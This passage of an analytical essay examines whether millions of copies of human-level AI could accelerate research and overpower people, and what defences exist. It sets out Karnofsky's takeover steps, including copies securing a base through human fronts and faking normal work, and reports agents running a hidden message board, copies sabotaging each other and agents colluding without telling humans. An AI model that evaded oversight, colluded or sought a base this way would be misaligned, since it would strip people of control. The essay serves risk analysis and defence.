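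No company could have enough chips to try everything at once and keep whatever works best. Trammell shows this with a model that has 10 trillion weights. Even if each weight could only be 0 or 1, the model would have 2 to the power 10 trillion possible settings. With today's storage, a machine that held them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and good choices depend on earlier results.

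He thinks that in the past these tools have usually improved fast enough, so that the main limit was a shortage of researchers. That could change if automation suddenly supplied a huge number of them. He describes three possibilities:

- If the tools improve at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, they never hold research back and the usual forecasts still apply.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, progress still explodes but takes longer to do so.
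- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate won't keep rising.

In Anthropic's game-building test, which used groups of up to 80 agents, newer Claude models combined their work much better than older ones. This hints that the limit on how much extra agents can help could rise quickly. But writing a game isn't research, and 80 agents is far fewer than 20 million.

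Trammell proposes a more direct test. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT train faster, and measure how far each group got in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work or spend their time coordinating. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far that point moved. The fixed time matters because ideas also get harder to find as a project goes on, and a longer test would mix up that effect with the effect of adding agents.

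### When the copies improve AI

A thousandfold increase in researchers speeds up most fields once. In AI research, it could also start the feedback loop that Shulman described in 2008. Chan and colleagues model the loop with the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to

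*A*^(λ−β)

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β. In this model, the returns to research effort, *r*, equal λ/β, which matches the *r* in Shulman's model when λ is 1.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) suggests calling what this kind of model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because when *A* measures efficiency, a higher *A* means more AI workers but doesn't make any of them cleverer.

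Chan and colleagues take their values of *r* from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated it from the history of three areas of AI research. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval lies entirely above 1, so the data for the other two areas are also consistent with progress that slows down. With λ at 1, an *r* of 0.73 would make each doubling of *A* take about 30% longer than the one before.

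To see how fast progress could become, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. After about eight and a half doublings, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about as long as software currently needs to double the efficiency of training. Nine doublings then take

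4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

### Problems with the 17 months

The value of 1.40 for λ is suspicious. It would mean that a thousand times as many researchers make progress nearly 16,000 times as fast, and Ord treats 1 as the maximum for λ. Even with *r* kept at 1.39, as in the calculation, progress would reach the tenfold pace after 23 months at λ = 1, 32 months at λ = 0.7 and about four and a half years at λ = 0.4.

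The estimates may be too high because they come from years in which companies were also adding computing power very quickly. Some software improvements, including the transformer design behind today's language models, give their full benefit only in large training runs. If computing power stopped growing while AI did the research, *r* would probably be lower than estimated. However, most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including these would raise *r*. The amount of research labour is also a rough guess, since Ho and Whitfill measured it by counting the people who had published papers in each area.

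The calculation also starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the one-off jump in speed when automation arrives. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as much research labour and λ was 0.4, every doubling would take about a sixteenth of the time.

If the calculation continued past the ninth doubling, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months, which nobody expects. Economists have tested such equations on growth of a few percent a year, and Chan and colleagues warn that the equations may not work for much faster growth or for very large numbers of researchers. In Trammell's model, an *r* above 1 leads to an explosion only if the tools for working in parallel also improve fast enough.

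The equation also assumes that AI can do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better software, which gets more AI research out of each chip and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Research tasks complement one another, so extra copies can't make up for a shortage of people to do the tasks AI can't. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

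### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, which requires chips. If a company gets a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers may have to wait to use them.

How much faster research would go with far more researchers depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing power by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully. When it is below 1, the available computing power limits total research effort, no matter how many researchers there are.

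For example, suppose researchers and computing power start out equally important, and a company gets a thousand times as many researchers with the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, research effort would rise about 330-fold at σ = 2.58. At σ = 0.5 it would almost double, and at σ = 0 it wouldn't rise at all.

When σ is above 1, progress explodes if λ is greater than β, as in the model used by Chan and colleagues. When σ is below 1, an explosion also requires new ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because it would mean that even a fixed team of human researchers could cause an explosion.

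They estimated σ from 27 company-years of spending data for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies spent a growing share of their research money on it. That suggests computing power can replace staff, and it leads to the σ estimate of 2.58.

But models were growing too, and an experiment may have to be nearly as large as the best models to be informative. The price of an experiment that size rose faster than wages. If companies spent a growing share of their money on such experiments even as their price rose, they probably couldn't do without them. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. In theory, σ can't be negative, so this estimate is effectively zero.

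The two estimates have opposite implications, and the data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year, because they had that ratio only for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. The high estimate is also uncertain, because it fell from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently.

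In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest an experiment in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and computing power. The experiment would cost less if AI agents did the labour. An even cheaper option is for the company to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

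Better ways of learning from small experiments would also help. If researchers could predict how a method will work at full size from a test a thousandth as large, they could run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test takes. Researchers can already make some such predictions. But if the predictions don't get better, the shortage of computing power will return as models grow, because the small tests have to grow too.

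### If the AI is small

A small human-level AI might change this. Nobody has data on one, so what follows is only an inference from the models above.

Whitfill and Wu's estimate of zero depends on experiments growing along with the best models. If a human-level AI had only a few billion weights, even a full-size experiment might need little computation. A phone can run a model with at most about 3.7 billion weights at 30 tokens a second. Training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens would take about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, at about six FLOP per weight for each token. The chips that OpenAI used for running models in late 2025 could do about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, enough for about 45 full-size experiments. If training took a thousand times as much computation, the same chips would need about three weeks for one experiment.

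That makes experiments cheap for a company with a data centre, but a single RTX 4090 graphics card would need about 85 years for the same training run, even at its full rated speed. However, if Byrnes is right that a brain-like AI could learn everything it needs on one gaming card, every owner of a gaming PC could run full-size experiments, and computing power would hardly limit research.

A small AI might not improve itself quickly. If it had to learn from a larger model's output, as many small models do now, the cost of training the larger model would still limit progress, even if small models were cheap to test.

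A small AI may also have less room to improve. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress becomes ten times as fast only after *A* has grown about 360-fold. If a human-level AI already fitted into 2 GB and all of that growth came from shrinking its weights, the weights would have to fit into about 5.5 MB, the size of a large photograph. Some of the growth could come from faster or cleverer copies instead. But developers who had got a human-level AI onto a phone would already have made many of the easiest efficiency gains.

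### The time between rounds

New AI researchers can't start work until their training is finished. A large training run can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Their equation ignores this wait because it treats improvement as continuous.

Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one round of the feedback loop takes. He finds that whether progress could, in theory, become infinitely fast depends more on the generation time than on the size of each improvement. One of his examples comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point the AIs would have completed infinitely many rounds.

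This works only because the rounds get shorter without limit. If every round takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many fit into any period, so progress could become extremely fast but never infinite, however much each round achieves.

The same point makes the 17-month calculation harder to believe. Its ninth doubling takes only about two weeks. If a training run still took three months, each new system would have to be about 64 times as good as the last to keep up that pace. If each was only twice as good, progress could never exceed one and a half times today's speed. Developers might avoid much of the wait by improving the same model repeatedly between large training runs, and more efficient methods would shorten the runs themselves, but nobody knows how much either would help.

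Ord thinks the generation time is very unlikely to be able to fall anywhere near zero. Some loops are quick. For example, an agent can rewrite its instructions and tools in seconds, but he expects those improvements to run out soon if the model itself stays the same. Better training methods take months, and a replacement for the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

So he suggests that progress might speed up as AI takes over the research, then level off at a fast but steady growth rate when the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally slow down as the software approaches its limits. More copies could get more done in each round, but they wouldn't do much to shorten a training run that was already using every chip it could.

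### What AI companies report

AI companies already give a lot of work to agents, so their figures are some evidence of whether more AI labour speeds up research. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

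Even so, Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as "rapid but largely steady". A very small share may still be small after a 100-fold increase. Writing code is also only part of research. If coding took up half of a researcher's time and AI did it instantly, the researcher would be at most twice as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in a METR survey estimated the benefit at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic staff estimated it at about four times. They think Anthropic's figure is very likely too high. Lines of code added per engineer per day rose about eightfold at Anthropic between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries.

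AI's research skills are also uneven. When Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview with human researchers on decisions about AI research, the model did better 64% of the time. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

Cunningham and colleagues use some of these figures to estimate whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. They measure ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that a 1% gain in software efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points. If each point made research 15% more productive, that increase would add about 1% to research effort. They also estimate that 1% more research effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency, so at 15% per point, each efficiency gain would lead to another of about the same size.

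They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes them four times as productive, the gain is about 9% per point, compounded.

Both numbers are uncertain. The 15% threshold is based on software efficiency tripling every year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold growth a year. That would lower the threshold to about 7% if nothing else changed, and a gain of 9% would be enough. However, the 9% is calculated as if everything that goes into research had become four times as productive, whereas AI has mainly helped the staff. If staff account for a third of research costs, as one estimate suggests for training models, making them four times as productive adds only about 3% per point, which is below both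 thresholds.

So acceleration probably can't sustain itself yet, though the gain per point appears to be rising. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that a measure of AI progress combining computing power and software efficiency would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have unusually good records at prediction. Both groups answered before most of the growth in the use of agents.

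Even if progress accelerates, it may come in spurts, because AI speeds up some kinds of software work much more than others. Suppose half the cost of running an AI comes from a part of the software that AI can't improve. Then even eliminating the other half of the cost would only double the system's efficiency, until AI learned to improve the remaining part.

### Fields that wait for the physical world

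Software is one of the easier fields to speed up, because AI agents can try a change, see whether it works and use the improved version immediately. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that three things determine how much AI can accelerate any field: the share of research tasks that AI does, how productive it is at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

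When the bottleneck is time spent waiting, Amdahl's law sets the limit:

| Share of the time that AI can't shorten | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 1% | 100 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 1.25 times |

Mathematics could be among the fields that speed up most, because a computer can check a formal proof without any laboratory work. Medicine would probably speed up much less. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two for thinking and eight for laboratory work and trials on patients. Even if unlimited copies did all the thinking instantly, the drug would still take eight years.

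But the copies could work on thousands of other drugs during those eight years. Patients might wait almost as long for the first new treatment but then get many at once, if there were enough laboratories, factories and volunteers to test them all. The copies might also make some trials unnecessary by predicting which drugs would fail. An accurate simulation of the human body would make many more unnecessary, but researchers would need a lot of measurements from real bodies to build one, and collecting those could take years.

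Better chips would let more copies run, but Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. If copies designed a better chip in an afternoon, they would still have to wait for a factory to make it. If the design needed a new kind of factory, they would also have to wait for somebody to build one.

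## Could a population of copies overpower people, and what could people do?

Karnofsky estimated how many copies a developer could run because he wanted to know whether they could win a conflict with people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he argues that AI systems no cleverer than humans could defeat humanity if they tried, that is, kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, as long as they were as numerous as a large nation and acted together. Other writers had focused on a superintelligence that could invent new weapons or manipulate people at will.

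### From servers to a headquarters

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever trains the first human-level AI can run several hundred million copies, over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves.
2. Companies put the copies to work because they are profitable. The copies do research, trade on financial markets, help to run firms and perhaps operate robots and military drones.
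3. The copies mostly behave well at first, because people could stop an early revolt by shutting down the few places that hold most of the servers.
4. Some of the copies gain control of a property where they can run servers and factories without interference. Karnofsky calls this an "AI headquarters".
5. The headquarters earns money, buys more computers, develops weapons and breaks into other people's systems, until governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.
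6. Copies elsewhere then join in. People can switch off the ones they catch, but they lose the use of their own servers and robots when they do.

The fourth step is the hardest. Karnofsky suggests that copies could recruit people with money, threats or a promise of good treatment later. A human ally could rent the servers and buy the land, so the headquarters would legally belong to a person and might not look odd to the authorities. Or the copies could stay on a company's servers and fake the signs of normal work. OpenAI's agents did something a little like this in July 2026, when they ran a message board for days on a system meant to keep them apart.

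Karnofsky thinks running very few copies might not make people safer, because an AI that escaped could then make many copies of itself with little competition for server space. He borrows Shulman's phrase for this, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The copies could multiply slowly, though, if they had to earn the rent for each new chip.

He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they think they can win.

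### Would the copies share an aim?

Karnofsky supposes, "for some weird reason", that AIs want to overthrow people and that they coordinate, then asks what would happen. He doesn't try to show that they would want to, so a reader can accept his claims about numbers and still think the conflict unlikely.

One reason to take the assumption seriously is that copies are so alike. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a detailed reply to Karnofsky, cites the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who expects the first generation of highly capable AIs to be either all safe or all unsafe. Near-identical systems should also be able to predict one another easily, and developers may train them to work in teams.

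But the three Claude copies in Anthropic's experiment had identical weights, and conflicting instructions were enough to make them sabotage each other's translation work.

Even copies that did share an aim might not act on it. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on takeover being easy, and that an AI's choice becomes more complicated if it isn't. A small calculation shows why. Say that a successful takeover is worth *S* to the AI, a failed one is worth *F* and carrying on as normal is worth *V*. If *p* is the chance of success, the attempt is worthwhile only if

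*p* > (*V* − *F*) ÷ (*S* − *F*)

With *S* at 100, *F* at 0 and *V* at 60, the AI needs a better than 60% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. If its ordinary life is worth only 5, any chance above 5% is enough. So people could make an attempt less attractive by giving AIs more of what they want in normal use, as well as by making takeover harder. This only helps with an AI that weighs its options in this way and has something to lose.

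A revolt also wouldn't need every copy. If 1% of Karnofsky's 317 million copies took part, they would outnumber the US armed forces. The outcome would then depend mostly on the other 99%, who could easily expose and stop the rebels if they sided with people, but might also ignore the revolt. The established agents in the Hugging Face incident mostly joined in, and none seems to have tried to tell a human. But those agents were trying to pass a test, so their behavior is weak evidence that they would have joined an attack on humanity.

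### A million new staff

*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* finds an AI takeover plausible but doubts that hundreds of millions of copies would contribute much to one. If a manager at a commodity trading firm suddenly got a million new employees, somebody would have to write job descriptions, decide who reports to whom and stop people from repeating each other's work. A million drones watching a city might be manageable, but office work needs careful organisation even with a thousand workers.

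The copies would also have little time, because the author expects the first developer to have human-level AI to itself for only six months to two years. New products need prototypes, trials, regulatory approval and customers, so most of what the copies invented in that time would still be only designs. The author can't see what a billion copies would add to hundreds of millions unless somebody had solved these problems first.

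There may be ways round this problem. Research may be easier to divide than office work, companies could prepare for years, and more capable AIs could manage the rest. But the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board had trouble keeping up with it after a few days, so even AIs that organise themselves face the problem.

One route to takeover starts with governments. If the United States and China both regard human-level AI as decisive, each may build fortified research sites with their own power supply, guarded against missiles, spies and hackers. Such a site would already have most of the features of the headquarters Karnofsky describes, and people would have built it willingly. Outsiders could not easily tell whether its defenses were protecting the AI from foreign spies or from its own overseers.

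This seems a more likely way for AIs to get a secure base than buying land through a human front. It also makes small hardware less important, because a government that pays for a fortified site can pay for data-centre chips.

### Cutting the power and the network

Software needs electricity and working machines, and people control both, so they could respond to a revolt by cutting the power. This would be a good plan if all the copies were in a few known data centres, but a much worse one if they had spread beyond them.

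Vermeer (2025), a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, examined three options in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. Each was something the United States could do alone and at short notice against a dangerous AI that had already spread around the world. The first was to set off nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground, but the pulse is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A metal-sided building without windows cuts the strength of the pulse to a tenth, so many servers might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack and fire back.

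The second option was to shut down the internet. Computers look up website names through a directory that depends on 13 root servers, run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. If all 13 went down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, when stored copies of the directory expired. However, an AI could use numerical addresses, which don't need the directory. People could also try to cut the network physically, but it has more than 1,500 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but he considers a complete shutdown impossible in any useful time. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to find and remove the copies without using the internet to organise the search.

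Vermeer excluded local measures that are far easier, such as cutting the power to one data centre, so his pessimism applies mainly to an AI that can run almost anywhere. An AI on phones is the extreme case. In a blackout, a busy phone would run out of battery within hours, but the blackout would have to cover every country where the copies were running.

### Repairs and factories

Over a longer period, replacing worn-out machines would be a bigger problem for the copies. If phones last two years, a billion copies would need half a billion new phones a year, or about 1.4 million a day. Making those phones takes mines, chip factories, power stations and many human workers.

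In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes a RAND study in which his team asked whether an AI could cause human extinction. They concluded that an AI would fail if it lacked any one of four things: extinction as a goal, control of the physical systems that would do the killing, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep going without human support. They judged extinction very hard to bring about but not impossible. People are numerous and widely scattered, and even a disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave over 800,000 alive.

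*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that the AI would not need to hurry, because once people had lost control, they would probably never get it back. That is a reasonable answer if the AI can keep its machines running in the meantime. It could do so without killing anyone, by keeping people working in the factories, which would count as defeat by Karnofsky's definition. The copies' dependence on human labour therefore protects people better against extinction than against losing control.

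### Acting without bodies

Copies have no bodies, but they could pay or threaten people to act for them, and they could operate robots and weapons remotely. An AI that ran a shop in San Francisco has already had human staff, though it needed its developers' help.

Copies could not always count on paying people to help them, because governments can freeze bank accounts and hired strangers may cheat or go to the police. Leaders who have raised armies have usually relied on personal loyalty as well as money, and it isn't clear that an AI on a screen could inspire such loyalty.

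New weapons would also take time to develop, however many engineers worked on them. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production. Copies could shorten the design work, but they would still need materials, specialised factories and tests. They might do better to take over existing weapons, so the amount of military equipment that people connect to AI probably matters more than the number of copies.

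### AI on people's side

If many companies and governments have human-level AI, they can use it to defend themselves. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about new weapons, but he thinks it fails if the defenders' AIs side with the attackers. He counts all AIs on one side and all people on the other because he assumes the AIs share an aim. The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether one accepts that assumption.

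The third option Vermeer examined was using AI against the rogue AI. One kind of program, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the same machines and take up computing power the rogue AI could otherwise use. Another would find the rogue copies and delete them. He considers these tools more promising than nuclear pulses or an internet shutdown, though still highly speculative. A program of the second kind might be too restricted to succeed if humans controlled it tightly, but with more freedom it could become dangerous itself.

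The hunters' main advantage would be computing power, although attackers would still need only one weak target. If a day of work took as much computing as GPT-5 is estimated to need, the chips OpenAI used to run its models in late 2025 could do roughly 300 times as much work as ten million hijacked streaming boxes. If both sides switched to the same more efficient model, each could run more copies, and the ratio would stay about the same.

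Defenders also have to work out who is attacking them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to identify who was responsible. That would be even harder if anyone with a phone could have started the attack.

### Why chip controls stop working

Vermeer found no reliable way to defeat an AI that had already spread, so he concluded that prevention matters most. The most developed method is control over advanced chips. Only a few companies can make them, and a large AI needs many at once, so they are a little like the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. Governments can license exports, track who owns the chips, look for smuggling and require features that reveal a chip's location. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to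 China since October 2022, though the limits have changed several times.

These controls can limit who runs an AI only as long as the AI needs such chips. If it fits on a gaming card, a government would have to track millions of computers in people's homes, and if it fits on a phone, several billion people already carry the hardware. If small models lagged behind large ones by as much for human-level AI as they do now, chip controls would work for about a year before it ran on a gaming card and perhaps another year or so before it ran on a phone.

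Chip controls would still do some good after that. A hostile group limited to phones and gaming cards would have slower copies, and probably fewer of them, than a government with data centres. The controls would also still slow anyone trying to train a larger model.

### What remains if a phone is enough

Controls on training would come first, because they can work before a dangerous model exists. Current rules are mostly based on how much computation a developer uses. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law on frontier AI applies above 10²⁶. Training the phone-sized model described earlier would take about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 1/45 of the European threshold and 1/450 of the Californian one.

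That gap may not matter if the small model has to learn from a large one, since the large one would be above both thresholds. If Byrnes is right that somebody could train a human-level AI on a single gaming card, these rules would not cover it, because an RTX 4090 would need about 3,800 years to do 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator could lower the threshold, but one low enough to cover a single gaming PC would also cover a huge number of students and hobbyists.

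The next defence is to keep the weights secret, which is harder when the file is small. A 2 TB file is about as large as the text that OpenAI's models produced every 38 minutes in late 2025, and a strict limit on outgoing data might catch it. A 2 GB file is as large as just over two seconds of that text, and an employee could carry it out on a memory stick.

Secrecy also conflicts with the main commercial reason for making a model so small, which is to put it on customers' devices. The maker can encrypt the file, but the device has to decrypt it to run the model, and skilled owners can often extract data from devices they control. A company that wanted to keep a small human-level AI secret would have to run it only on its own servers. The company could then monitor how customers used the AI and cut off suspicious accounts.

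If the weights got out anyway, people could only watch devices and networks for unusual activity and fix the flaws that copies use to get in. Both methods have the weaknesses described earlier, especially on cheap devices that rarely get updates.

### Open release

Developers who release weights openly give up most of these controls. Deleting the file from a website doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone who has one can run it offline, pass it on or retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Developers can also lose control through a leak. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download.

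The developers who release open models are often not the first to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI most recently estimated that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, while its comparison on private tests found a lag of 8 to 10 months. Unless developers or governments changed their policy, an open human-level AI might appear within a year of the first closed one. That would leave very little time to fix software and replace old devices.

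Open release benefits outside researchers, who can study the models, and defenders, who can run them without a company's permission. No single country can stop it. If American companies kept their weights private, people could still download models from China, such as Alibaba's Qwen series.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* favours making infrastructure tough enough to withstand an attack by a hostile AI. It cites an optimistic RAND paper on protecting critical systems in the United States, even against a superintelligence. Such defences would work against an escaped AI, a government or somebody with a downloaded model. They are among the few measures that would still help after an open release, though nobody has shown that they would hold against a large population of capable copies.

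### What governments and developers have adopted

Governments have begun to require protection for secret weights. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure the models and the buildings and equipment that house them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have gone further by restricting exports of the most advanced models' weights, except open weights, but a new administration scrapped it that May.

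At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies pledged to protect unreleased weights against hackers and disloyal staff. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stricter security, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights. These limits help protect today's large models, but they would do little to protect a 2 GB one.

At the same summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU listed self-replication among the abilities that could pose severe risks. The AI Act mentions models "making copies of themselves". According to Longterm Wiki, METR's work on self-replication informed the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could get resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

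The companies have since given self-replication less prominence. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with broader tests of autonomy, and later versions of DeepMind's framework focus on AI research and on whether a model could undermine human control. OpenAI's April 2025 framework put self-replication in a category for further research, without the fixed thresholds it set for biological weapons or hacking. METR gave a specific replication threshold low priority and preferred to test more general abilities, such as adapting to new situations, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. It did so even though it thought authorities probably couldn't shut down well-hidden groups of rogue AIs.

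Qwen3.6-27B can already copy itself between badly protected servers, and anybody can download it, but its copies are probably too weak to defend themselves for long or do a person's job. A threshold based only on whether a model can copy itself would class Qwen3.6-27B as a major danger. A better threshold would depend on whether copies could find new machines faster than people removed the copies. No developer has published a test that measures both rates.
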